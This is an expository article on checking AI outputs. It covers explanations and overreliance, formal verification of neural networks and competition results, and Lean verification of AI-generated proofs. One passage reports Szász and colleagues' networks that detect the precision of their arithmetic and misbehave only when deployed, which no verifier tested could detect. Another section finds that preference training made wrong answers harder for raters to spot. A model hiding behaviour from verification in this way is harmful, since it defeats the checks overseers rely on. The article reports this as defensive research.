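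Some medical studies have found benefits from explanations, but not all of them tested whether people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. It therefore could not measure overreliance, and any explanation that made people agree with the advice more often would have raised their accuracy.

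### Measuring whether a written justification helps

Language models can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, cite a study by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which explanations raised people's confidence in wrong answers even when they added no information. They also cite studies, including work by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which explanations made people more likely to agree with a system, whether or not it was right.

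Zhu and colleagues propose a score for how well a model's justifications help a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A rater, who can be a person or another language model, judges whether an answer is correct. One judgement uses only the question and the answer, and another also uses the justification. The first judgement and the truth together sort the answers into four cells:

- FP (false positive): the answer is wrong, and the rater accepted it without the justification.
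- TN (true negative): the answer is wrong, and the rater rejected it.
- FN (false negative): the answer is right, and the rater rejected it.
- TP (true positive): the answer is right, and the rater accepted it.

For each cell, *v* is the share of answers that the rater judges correctly when the justification is available. The *balanced verifiability score* is the average of the four:

*v*_bal = ¼ × (*v*_FP + *v*_TN + *v*_FN + *v*_TP)

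The equal weights prevent a rater from scoring well by trusting an accurate model. If a model is right 90% of the time, somebody who accepts every answer is right 90% of the time too, without reading anything. On the balanced score she gets 0.5, as do raters with other strategies that make no use of the justification:

| Cell | Accepts every answer | Keeps the first verdict | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
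| FP | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| TN | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| FN | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| TP | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *v*_bal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A score of 0.5 therefore means that raters who read the justification do no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that they are always right.

Three language models made most of the judgements in the study, so Zhu and colleagues compared them with 19 university students. They used 40 competition-style mathematics questions with a model's answers, ten from each cell. After passing a test of mathematics and reading, each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight with one. The students were right on 83.6% of the answers without a justification and 80.9% of those with one. The difference is about four judgements out of roughly 150 in each condition, too few to show that justifications did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

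The language models gained much more from the justifications than the students did. When the models had to answer immediately, they were right 55.0% of the time when they saw only the answer and 84.8% of the time when they also saw the justification. Justifications may mainly help raters who can't work out the answer themselves, and the students often could.

In the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues let the language models reason first when judging an answer by itself, but not when judging it with its justification, because this setup matched the students best. The models' agreement with the students was still only moderate, with Cohen's kappa scores of 0.48 and 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The setup may also understate what a careful reader could catch, since the models' accuracy with justifications rose to 90.8% when they could reason first.

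### More accurate models, less visible errors

Developers usually train a language model first on example answers and then on comparisons between answers, so that it writes responses people prefer. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of this second step, called preference training, on Tulu3.1-8B, a small open model. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the model's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.2%, but its justifications became less useful for finding the remaining errors.

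| Cell | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| FP (wrong, accepted without the justification) | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| TN (wrong, rejected without it) | 0.872 | 0.824 |
| FN (right, rejected without it) | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| TP (right, accepted without it) | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| *v*_bal | 0.854 | 0.823 |

The overall score fell only on these arithmetic problems. It rose on the other three benchmarks, both for Tulu and for a second model, OLMo2-7B. But across the two models and four benchmarks, raters caught a smaller share of the wrong answers after preference training in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and in the FN cell they recognised more of the right answers in all eight comparisons. The raters had become more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, much like the people who read recommendations with explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

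Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes the justifications of wrong answers more fluent, which removes cues to the error. Alternatively, the more accurate model may no longer make obvious mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to see however they are explained. The fall in the overall score is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. The paper reports two different scores for the final version of Tulu on the arithmetic problems, 0.839 in one table and 0.788 in another, with the same accuracy of 88.2%.

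A comparison of seven models shows larger differences. On the arithmetic problems, DeepSeek-V3 had an accuracy of 95.9% and a verifiability score of 0.569, while Llama3.1-8B had an accuracy of 77.9% and a score of 0.804. When raters had accepted a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3 without seeing its justification, reading the justification led them to reject the answer only 7% of the time. On all five benchmarks, more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability scores, although Llama4-Maverick had the highest score on the competition mathematics problems with an accuracy of 90.3%. Each benchmark contributed only 200 questions, so the most accurate models gave few wrong answers to judge, and their scores on wrong answers are rough.

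Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style did not reliably help. Zhu and colleagues tried numbered steps, formal language and shorter text, and on the arithmetic problems all three lowered the score for every model they tested. They also made each model's least confident answers sound uncertain. This was generally no better than making all the answers sound uncertain, because a model's confidence was often a poor guide to whether its answer was right.

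Two methods did help, and both use information from outside the original justification. *Reflect-and-rephrase* compares a solution with alternative solutions to the same problem and rewrites it to point out where they disagree. It raised the score on mathematics by 0.024 to 0.083 for all three models and both benchmarks, but had no consistent effect on factual questions. *Oracle-rephrase* splits a justification into separate claims, uses a stronger language model to check each one, and inserts a visible note wherever a claim is false or can't be confirmed. It raised the score on factual questions by 0.026 to 0.086.

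The quality of the notes depends on the stronger model that writes them, so a reader who relies on them is trusting a second system that may also be wrong.

### Whether faithful explanations help people predict a model

The explanations in these experiments might have failed because they described the models badly. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether people understand a system better when its explanations are more faithful. They showed 200 people with university degrees a series of jagged curves, which a simulated AI sorted into two classes according to whether a short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heat map highlighted the stretch that the AI supposedly used. The highlighted area overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the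 AI's decisions on 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | not compared here |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Lower faithfulness hurt people's performance, but not in proportion. People did clearly worse at 70% faithfulness than at 100%, but a further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Raising a method's faithfulness score from 55% to 70% may therefore not help its users.

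Even completely faithful heat maps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the AI's 20 decisions, and many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern the AI used. The heat maps showed where to look, but people still had to work out what mattered there. Participants' sense of understanding was also unreliable. Well over a third of those with the least faithful heat maps believed they understood the AI, although as a group they predicted its decisions barely better than chance.

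The simulated AI in this experiment was always right, so the experiment doesn't directly measure whether people catch errors. Every group also received an explanation, so the results can't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none. Baer and colleagues propose separately varying whether the AI is right and whether the explanation is correct, which would show whether people notice a flawed rule when an explanation describes it faithfully.

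### When checking is cheaper than solving

The best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from five experiments with 731 people in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot tests. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

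The first experiment, with 340 people, compared suggestions with and without the highlighted path in mazes of three sizes. The path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). On the statistical model's scale, where 0 means no difference, the reduction was 1.74, with a 95% credible interval of 0.89 to 2.76. The estimate was 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) for 10 by 10 mazes. For 25 by 25 mazes it was 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08), so a benefit at that size is quite possible.

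Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by proposing that people tend to weigh effort against reward when deciding whether to solve the maze themselves, check the AI's suggestion, or simply accept it. Suppose a participant earns 50 cents for each correct answer and the AI is wrong one time in five. Checking can then gain her at most 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents per maze on average, so it is worthwhile only if she would make the effort for that amount. With a bonus of one cent, the most she can gain is a fifth of a cent. In an experiment with 114 people, overreliance was indeed lower with the 50-cent bonus than with the one-cent bonus.

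People are more likely to check an answer if the explanation makes checking easier. A small maze is easy to solve without help, so highlighting the path saves little effort, but in a large maze, following a highlighted path is much easier than searching for the exit. Another version of the explanation gave the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". These contained the same error as the highlighted path, but people had to trace each step through the maze to find it, and overreliance was no lower than without any explanation.

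This accounts for much of the difference between the mazes and the earlier experiments. As Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, reading an explanation of a text can take as much effort as reading the text. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment needed only about 17 seconds per review, so highlighting words could save them little effort.

Another advantage of the mazes was that every wrong suggestion came with a visibly faulty path. Reducing the effort of checking can't provide this for other tasks. The words that support a wrong verdict on a review, for example, really are in the text. Zhu and colleagues' simplified justifications took less effort to read but did not make errors easier to find. Their two successful methods worked by marking possible errors that were not apparent from the original text.

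Designers can also make people think harder instead of making checking easier. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, the interface used measures such as delaying the explanation. People accepted both wrong and right advice less often, so their overall results did not improve significantly. They performed best with the versions of the interface that they liked and trusted least.

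Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to make the AI's errors obvious by colouring the rest of the path blue once it had crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was very small, but the result is unsurprising because the colour marked which suggestions were wrong. Software that can detect when a path crosses a wall could also reject the suggestion before anyone sees it.

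## What formal verification of a model guarantees

A program that detects when a path crosses a wall checks one maze at a time. *Formal verification* of a model proves something about its outputs for a whole set of inputs, including inputs that nobody has ever tried. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the usual form of the problem. The specification has a condition *P* on the input and a condition *Q* on the output, and for a network *f* one has to decide whether

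for every *x*: if *P*(*x*) holds, then *Q*(*f*(*x*)) holds

An input that meets *P* but whose output does not meet *Q* is a *counterexample*, and a single one refutes the claim.

The standard case is *local robustness*. Take an input *x*₀, such as a photograph, and a maximum change *ε*. The network is robust at *x*₀ if

for every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ *ε*: class(*x*) = class(*x*₀)

Here class(*x*) is the class the network scores highest, and ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ is a distance, often the largest change to any single pixel value. Both sides of the equation are the network's predictions, and the true class does not appear in the formula.

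Testing cannot establish such a claim. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move up or down by one step, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² possible pictures, a number with 1,466 digits. Developers can search these pictures for a counterexample, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists, as *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde et al., 2026) points out.

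A *verifier* is a program that tries to find a proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete.

### A proof by hand

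Many neural networks consist of weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A very small one has two inputs and computes ReLU(2*a* − *b*) − 0.5. It assigns the positive class if the output is above zero and the negative class if it is below. At *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the output is 1. To prove that the class stays the same when each input changes by up to 0.1, one can calculate the lowest and highest possible values at each step of the computation.

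| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| *b* | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2*a* − *b* | 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 | 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8 |
| ReLU(2*a* − *b*) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Output | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The table proves that the output is at least 0.7 for all of the infinitely many inputs in this range, so the network assigns them all to the positive class.

Now suppose *a* and *b* are measurements from a healthy patient, so the true class is negative. Every line of the table remains correct, but the network is wrong about this patient, and the proof guarantees that it would still be wrong if a second measurement differed by up to 0.1. Robustness makes this mistake harder to notice, because repeating the measurement would seem to confirm the diagnosis.

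### Why exact proofs can take so long

Interval bounds are sound but not complete. For example, a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1 might compute ReLU(*x* + 1) − ReLU(*x*) + 0.5. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the interval method gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and cannot certify the positive class. The true minimum is 0.5. The bound is too low because it combines a first term of 0, which occurs only at *x* = −1, with a second term of 1, which occurs only at *x* = 1.

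*Branch and bound* solves this by dividing the inputs into smaller sets and bounding each one separately. For *x* between −1 and 0, the second term is always 0, so the output is at least 0 − 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. For *x* between 0 and 1, the first term is at least 1 and the second at most 1, so the output is again at least 0.5. Together, the two proofs cover the whole range. The verifier keeps dividing any undecided parts until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

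A tighter bound can make the division unnecessary. Gokavarapu and colleagues give the usual upper bound for a ReLU whose input *s* ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*. It is the straight line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends, *u*(*s* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). In the example, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2, while ReLU(*x* + 1) is exactly *x* + 1. The network's output is therefore at least (*x* + 1) − (*x* + 1)/2 + 0.5, which is never below 0.5. The leading verifiers combine such linear bounds with branch and bound.

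In the worst case, however, the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Szász and colleagues, citing a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues, state that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast in all cases would therefore also solve a large family of hard problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

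*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems that turn 3-SAT puzzles, a standard type of hard logical puzzle, into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or not *x*₃", and solving it means determining whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₁ − *x*₂) is 1 when this clause is false and 0 otherwise. Another formula, ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1), is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so it can rule out values that are neither true nor false. A complete verifier for the resulting network has to solve the puzzle.

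*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) includes PyRAT, a tool whose developers call it complete for ReLU networks because it always reaches a yes or no "given enough time". For a large network, that time may be too long to be practical.

### Certificates that hold with high probability

*Randomised smoothing* avoids this problem by giving up certainty. It needs only the ability to run the model. The user adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on every noisy copy and takes the most frequent class as the answer. Suppose the noise in each input value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and the classifier would assign the winning class to a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, where *p* is more than half. Then the answer stays the same for every input within a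 distance of

*r* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. (A *p* of 0.84 corresponds to about one.) Distance here is the ordinary straight-line distance. In the least favourable case, the classifier's boundary is a flat surface exactly *r* away, and an input moved that far would have half of its noisy copies on each side.

The formula is a theorem, but nobody can compute *p* exactly for a large network, so users estimate it. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same class, users can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.993. With *σ* = 0.5, this gives a radius of about 1.23. For each input, there is up to a 1 in 1,000 chance that an unlucky sample produces a false certificate, a risk the interval proof does not carry. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that certifies its model this way must also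 run it on noisy copies of each input in deployment.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

The competition is the best available record of what exact methods can handle. Every year, its organisers run all the participants' tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong result loses 150. The main part had 16 sets of problems in 2025 and 24 in 2026, when the sets contained 467 networks and 3,373 problems.

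The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of these problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and refuting it in 1,182. A deliberately simple tool, which only searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds without dividing the inputs, solved 46%. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
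| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence keep the desired class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about which advice is allowed | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Database and video-streaming software | 33,000 to 37 million | Limited error; larger inputs give larger outputs | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness, *ε* = 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
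| Tiny ImageNet photo classifier | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | Robustness to changes in one pixel, several or all | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall figure depends on the mix of problems. Nearly a third concern the small sentence classifiers, and without those problems the winner's share falls to 91%. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard its problems are. The winner settled every problem for VGG-16, some of which allow only a few pixels to change, but left more than a third undecided for vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and the people who proposed the transformer problems had removed the easy ones. All of the networks are far smaller than a large language model.

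The requirement that larger inputs give larger outputs is the same kind of property as the lender's guarantee about rising incomes, which took one line of algebra to prove.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this can reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for such networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has also proved local robustness. One network trained to be robust to changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value had an accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. With the same architecture and a limit of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Certified accuracy, unlike robustness, depends partly on whether the classifications are correct, which could be checked only because people had labelled the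 test images.

### Collision warnings and tumours

ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, shows what a meaningful specification looks like. Each of its 45 networks takes five inputs, which describe the distance, angles and speeds of the aircraft and an intruder, and outputs one of five pieces of advice: turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the engineers who designed the software wrote the properties to be verified. Property 3 requires that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The engineers could write this as ranges for the five inputs and a condition on the output, because every input is a physical quantity with a known meaning.

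When researchers first tried to verify these networks, checking a single property took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In a 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved in 139 cases that no combination of inputs in the stated ranges breaks the rule, and found a combination that does in the other 47. Some of these 47 violations may be less alarming than they sound, because the competition applies four of the properties to all 45 networks, which the original researchers did only in later work.

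A proved property may leave out most of what people want from a model. A network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy Property 3 but be useless. Showing that the advice prevents collisions would also require modeling how both aircraft move afterward.

Nobody can write even a partial rule of this kind for "this image shows a tumour", because the inputs are pixel brightness values and no known formula over them picks out the images that show a tumour. More generally, Cordeiro and colleagues note that a specification should cover the inputs a network will receive in use, but that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of those inputs. The usual substitute is to require robustness in a small region around each training image.

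This substitute gives little assurance about a new patient, because her scan will almost certainly lie outside all of those regions. A hospital could have a verifier certify the region around her scan, but since no doctor has labelled it yet, the proof would show only that the network gives the same answer for similar images. A classifier that relies on a hospital's marker instead of the disease could easily pass, because changing each pixel by 1/255 does not hide a marker. The requirement may even be wrong for some scans. If an early tumour is faint enough, the images with and without it may lie within *ε* of each other, and a network that is robust there must misclassify one of them.

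The sentence classifiers have a similar problem. They are meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks for medical advice or asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, converted those too, and took the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. A proof covers every point in the box, but not the language model that produced the points. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. Also, some of the 662 counterexamples may be points that no sentence produces. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference between a problem and its numerical representation the *embedding gap*.

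### The model in use

A proof about a network usually treats its computations as exact arithmetic with real numbers. Computers use *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In the common double-precision format, 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than is available and, with downward rounding, becomes 2⁵³, so the result is 0. If the computer subtracts first, the result is 1. A classifier that then subtracted 0.5 and chose a class by the sign would assign a different class depending on the order.

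Programs that run many operations in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order on different hardware, or from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish *theoretical* soundness, which concerns the exact network, from *practical* soundness, which concerns the network as it runs in a particular environment. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. Running the verifier with higher precision does not help, because the proof would still be about the exact network, while users run the rounded one.

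Such differences are usually tiny and matter mainly for inputs near a decision boundary, but someone could exploit them deliberately. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a network can be harmless in exact arithmetic but misclassify most inputs when deployed. Every verifier they tested failed to detect this. A possible remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which lets developers limit the total rounding error in advance.

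The organisers of VNN-COMP have a milder version of this problem, because a counterexample may violate a property on one computer and narrowly satisfy it on another. In 2026, they ran every submitted counterexample with one fixed version of the software. If the output fell short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise tools that claimed to have proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts repeatable but doesn't settle the borderline cases for every implementation.

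Converting a network to another file format can also make the verified network differ from the original. Verifiers usually read networks from files in the ONNX format, so the proof applies to the converted network. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that it is impossible to prove that a conversion preserves the network's behaviour, because the ONNX documentation does not define the format's operations precisely.

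### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs and contain bugs. In the main part of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool had 955 such results, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. These counts may miss false claims of proof, because the organisers do not know the right answer to most of the problems.

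A claim that a network breaks a property is much easier to check than a claim that it never does. To report a violation, a tool must supply an input that the organisers can run through the network, but to claim a proof, it only has to report success. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the winner proved 123. ACT returned ten incorrect results on other problems, though it may be better at this task. Its score on the transformers is weak evidence that its proofs are right, because the people who proposed those problems had removed most cases with known counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require a written proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

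An error in a certifier can be very large. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a program by Leino and colleagues that certifies outputs quickly, using a limit on how fast a network's scores can change. If the difference between two classes' scores changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, moving the input by *ε* changes the difference by at most *εL*. The program certifies an answer if the winning class leads every other class by more than this amount. For example, with a lead of 3 and an *L* of 2, the answer is safe for *ε* = 1, because the lead can shrink by at most 2.

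The guarantee holds only if the program does not underestimate *L*. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. These changes cancel out, so the network's behaviour and the true limit stayed essentially the same. But a bug made the program compute a far smaller *L* for layers with small weights. It reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust to changes of size 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks of that size for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

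They also found that the program certified any output in which all classes had the same score, even though the slightest change could break the tie, and that rounding could reduce *L* to zero for networks with very small weights. The program also estimated *L* with an approximation that can be too low, so it would have been unsound even without bugs.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool that checks whether code meets its specification. The replacement uses a method that never underestimates *L*, and it computes with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. Dafny checked a proof that every output the program certifies meets the definition of robustness. Users still have to trust Dafny itself, and Tobler and colleagues note that some floating-point problems remain.

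## Checking an output without understanding the model

Verifiers can prove properties only of networks far smaller than a large language model. But someone who needs a single answer, and can check that answer directly, doesn't need a proof about the whole model or an account of how it found the answer.

Checking an output without understanding the model works best when the answer is easier to check than to find. Checking that 101 and 103 are the prime factors of 10,403 takes one multiplication, but finding them by trial division takes 26 divisions, one for each prime up to 101. The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. If a number is the product of two 20-digit primes, multiplying them on paper takes 400 single-digit multiplications and some addition, while finding them by trial division takes more than 10¹⁷ divisions. Better factoring methods need fewer steps, but still more than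 checking does.

### How Lean checks a proof

A mathematical proof is also usually easier to check than to find, but a proof in ordinary prose can still take experts a long time to check. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI posted a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and noted that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

A *proof assistant* gives much of this work to a computer. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a program to check every step. Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number *n* is even if *n* = *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. The proof starts from *n* = *a* + *a* and *m* = *b* + *b*, and uses *a* + *b* as the number whose double is *n* + *m*. Lean's *kernel*, the small part of the software that checks finished proofs,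 confirms that (*a* + *a*) + (*b* + *b*) = (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*) follows from the rules of addition. If an AI system had proposed *a* × *b* instead, the kernel would have rejected the proof, because doubling *a* × *b* does not always give *n* + *m*. When *n* = 2 and *m* = 4, it gives 4, but *n* + *m* is 6.

A long proof consists of many such steps. The AI system that writes them may fail thousands of times, and the software that breaks them down for the kernel may have bugs, but the kernel should accept a false theorem only if the kernel itself is wrong or the author has added an unproved assumption. Lean lets authors add their own axioms, or write "sorry" where a proof is missing, so readers have to check for both.

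They also have to check that the formal theorem is the one they care about. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Somebody might formalise it as "for every *N* there is a number *p* such that, if *p* is prime, then *p* is greater than *N* and *p* + 2 is prime". Choosing *p* = 4 proves this trivially, because 4 is not prime and an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Lean would accept this proof, but it would not prove the twin prime conjecture.

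### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, and according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge does not yet understand all of its arguments.

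A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) The statement gives four grounds:

- The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported after trying it.
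- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did several other checkers written in different programming languages.

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran several checkers himself. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese news page, reports that one took about three minutes and another about 28, and that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

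This is very strong evidence that the theorem is true, and it hardly depends on anyone understanding Claude or even the proof. But it does not give mathematicians the understanding they usually want from a proof. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, quoted from a Financial Times article in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), says that knowing why a result holds matters as much in mathematics as knowing that it does. The Clay Mathematics Institute will not consider awarding its million-dollar prize for a solution until the proof has appeared in an eligible publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

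### When the paper and the Lean code differ

Alpöge released his proof as code, but AI companies often publish a readable paper alongside Lean code, and the code does not necessarily show that the paper is right. In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper and Lean code for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and announced that some solutions break down in finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, by OpenAI's account, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

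*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two versions and finds that they differ. One lemma in the paper version bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs the first *m* + 5. The Lean theorem is weaker, because it requires control of one more derivative to reach the same conclusion, so it does not confirm the lemma. The bounds differ because the two proofs estimate the same quantity with different infinite sums. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

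In their simplest example, the researchers gave a chatbot a faulty proof that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The statement is true because the polynomial equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), but the proof used the incorrect factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². (At *x* = 0 the incorrect product is −1, while the polynomial is 1.) When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that the translation had succeeded might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

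Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the Navier–Stokes theorem and do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Even so, a mathematician who wants to reuse the stronger lemma can't rely on the Lean check for it.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their theorem covers all possible texts, including extremely ambiguous ones. People can still settle what a particular statement means, as the Lean and Mathlib communities did for the Riemann hypothesis.

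### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, each with a formal proof. OpenAI's next large release, "Sharing AI progress in mathematics", was less thoroughly checked. Published on 6 October, it contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

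Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released have a Lean proof. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warns that results without a Lean proof may contain errors. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts.

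Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he is concerned about those without a Lean check. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory, and only one had a Lean proof. He expects acceptance to take time.

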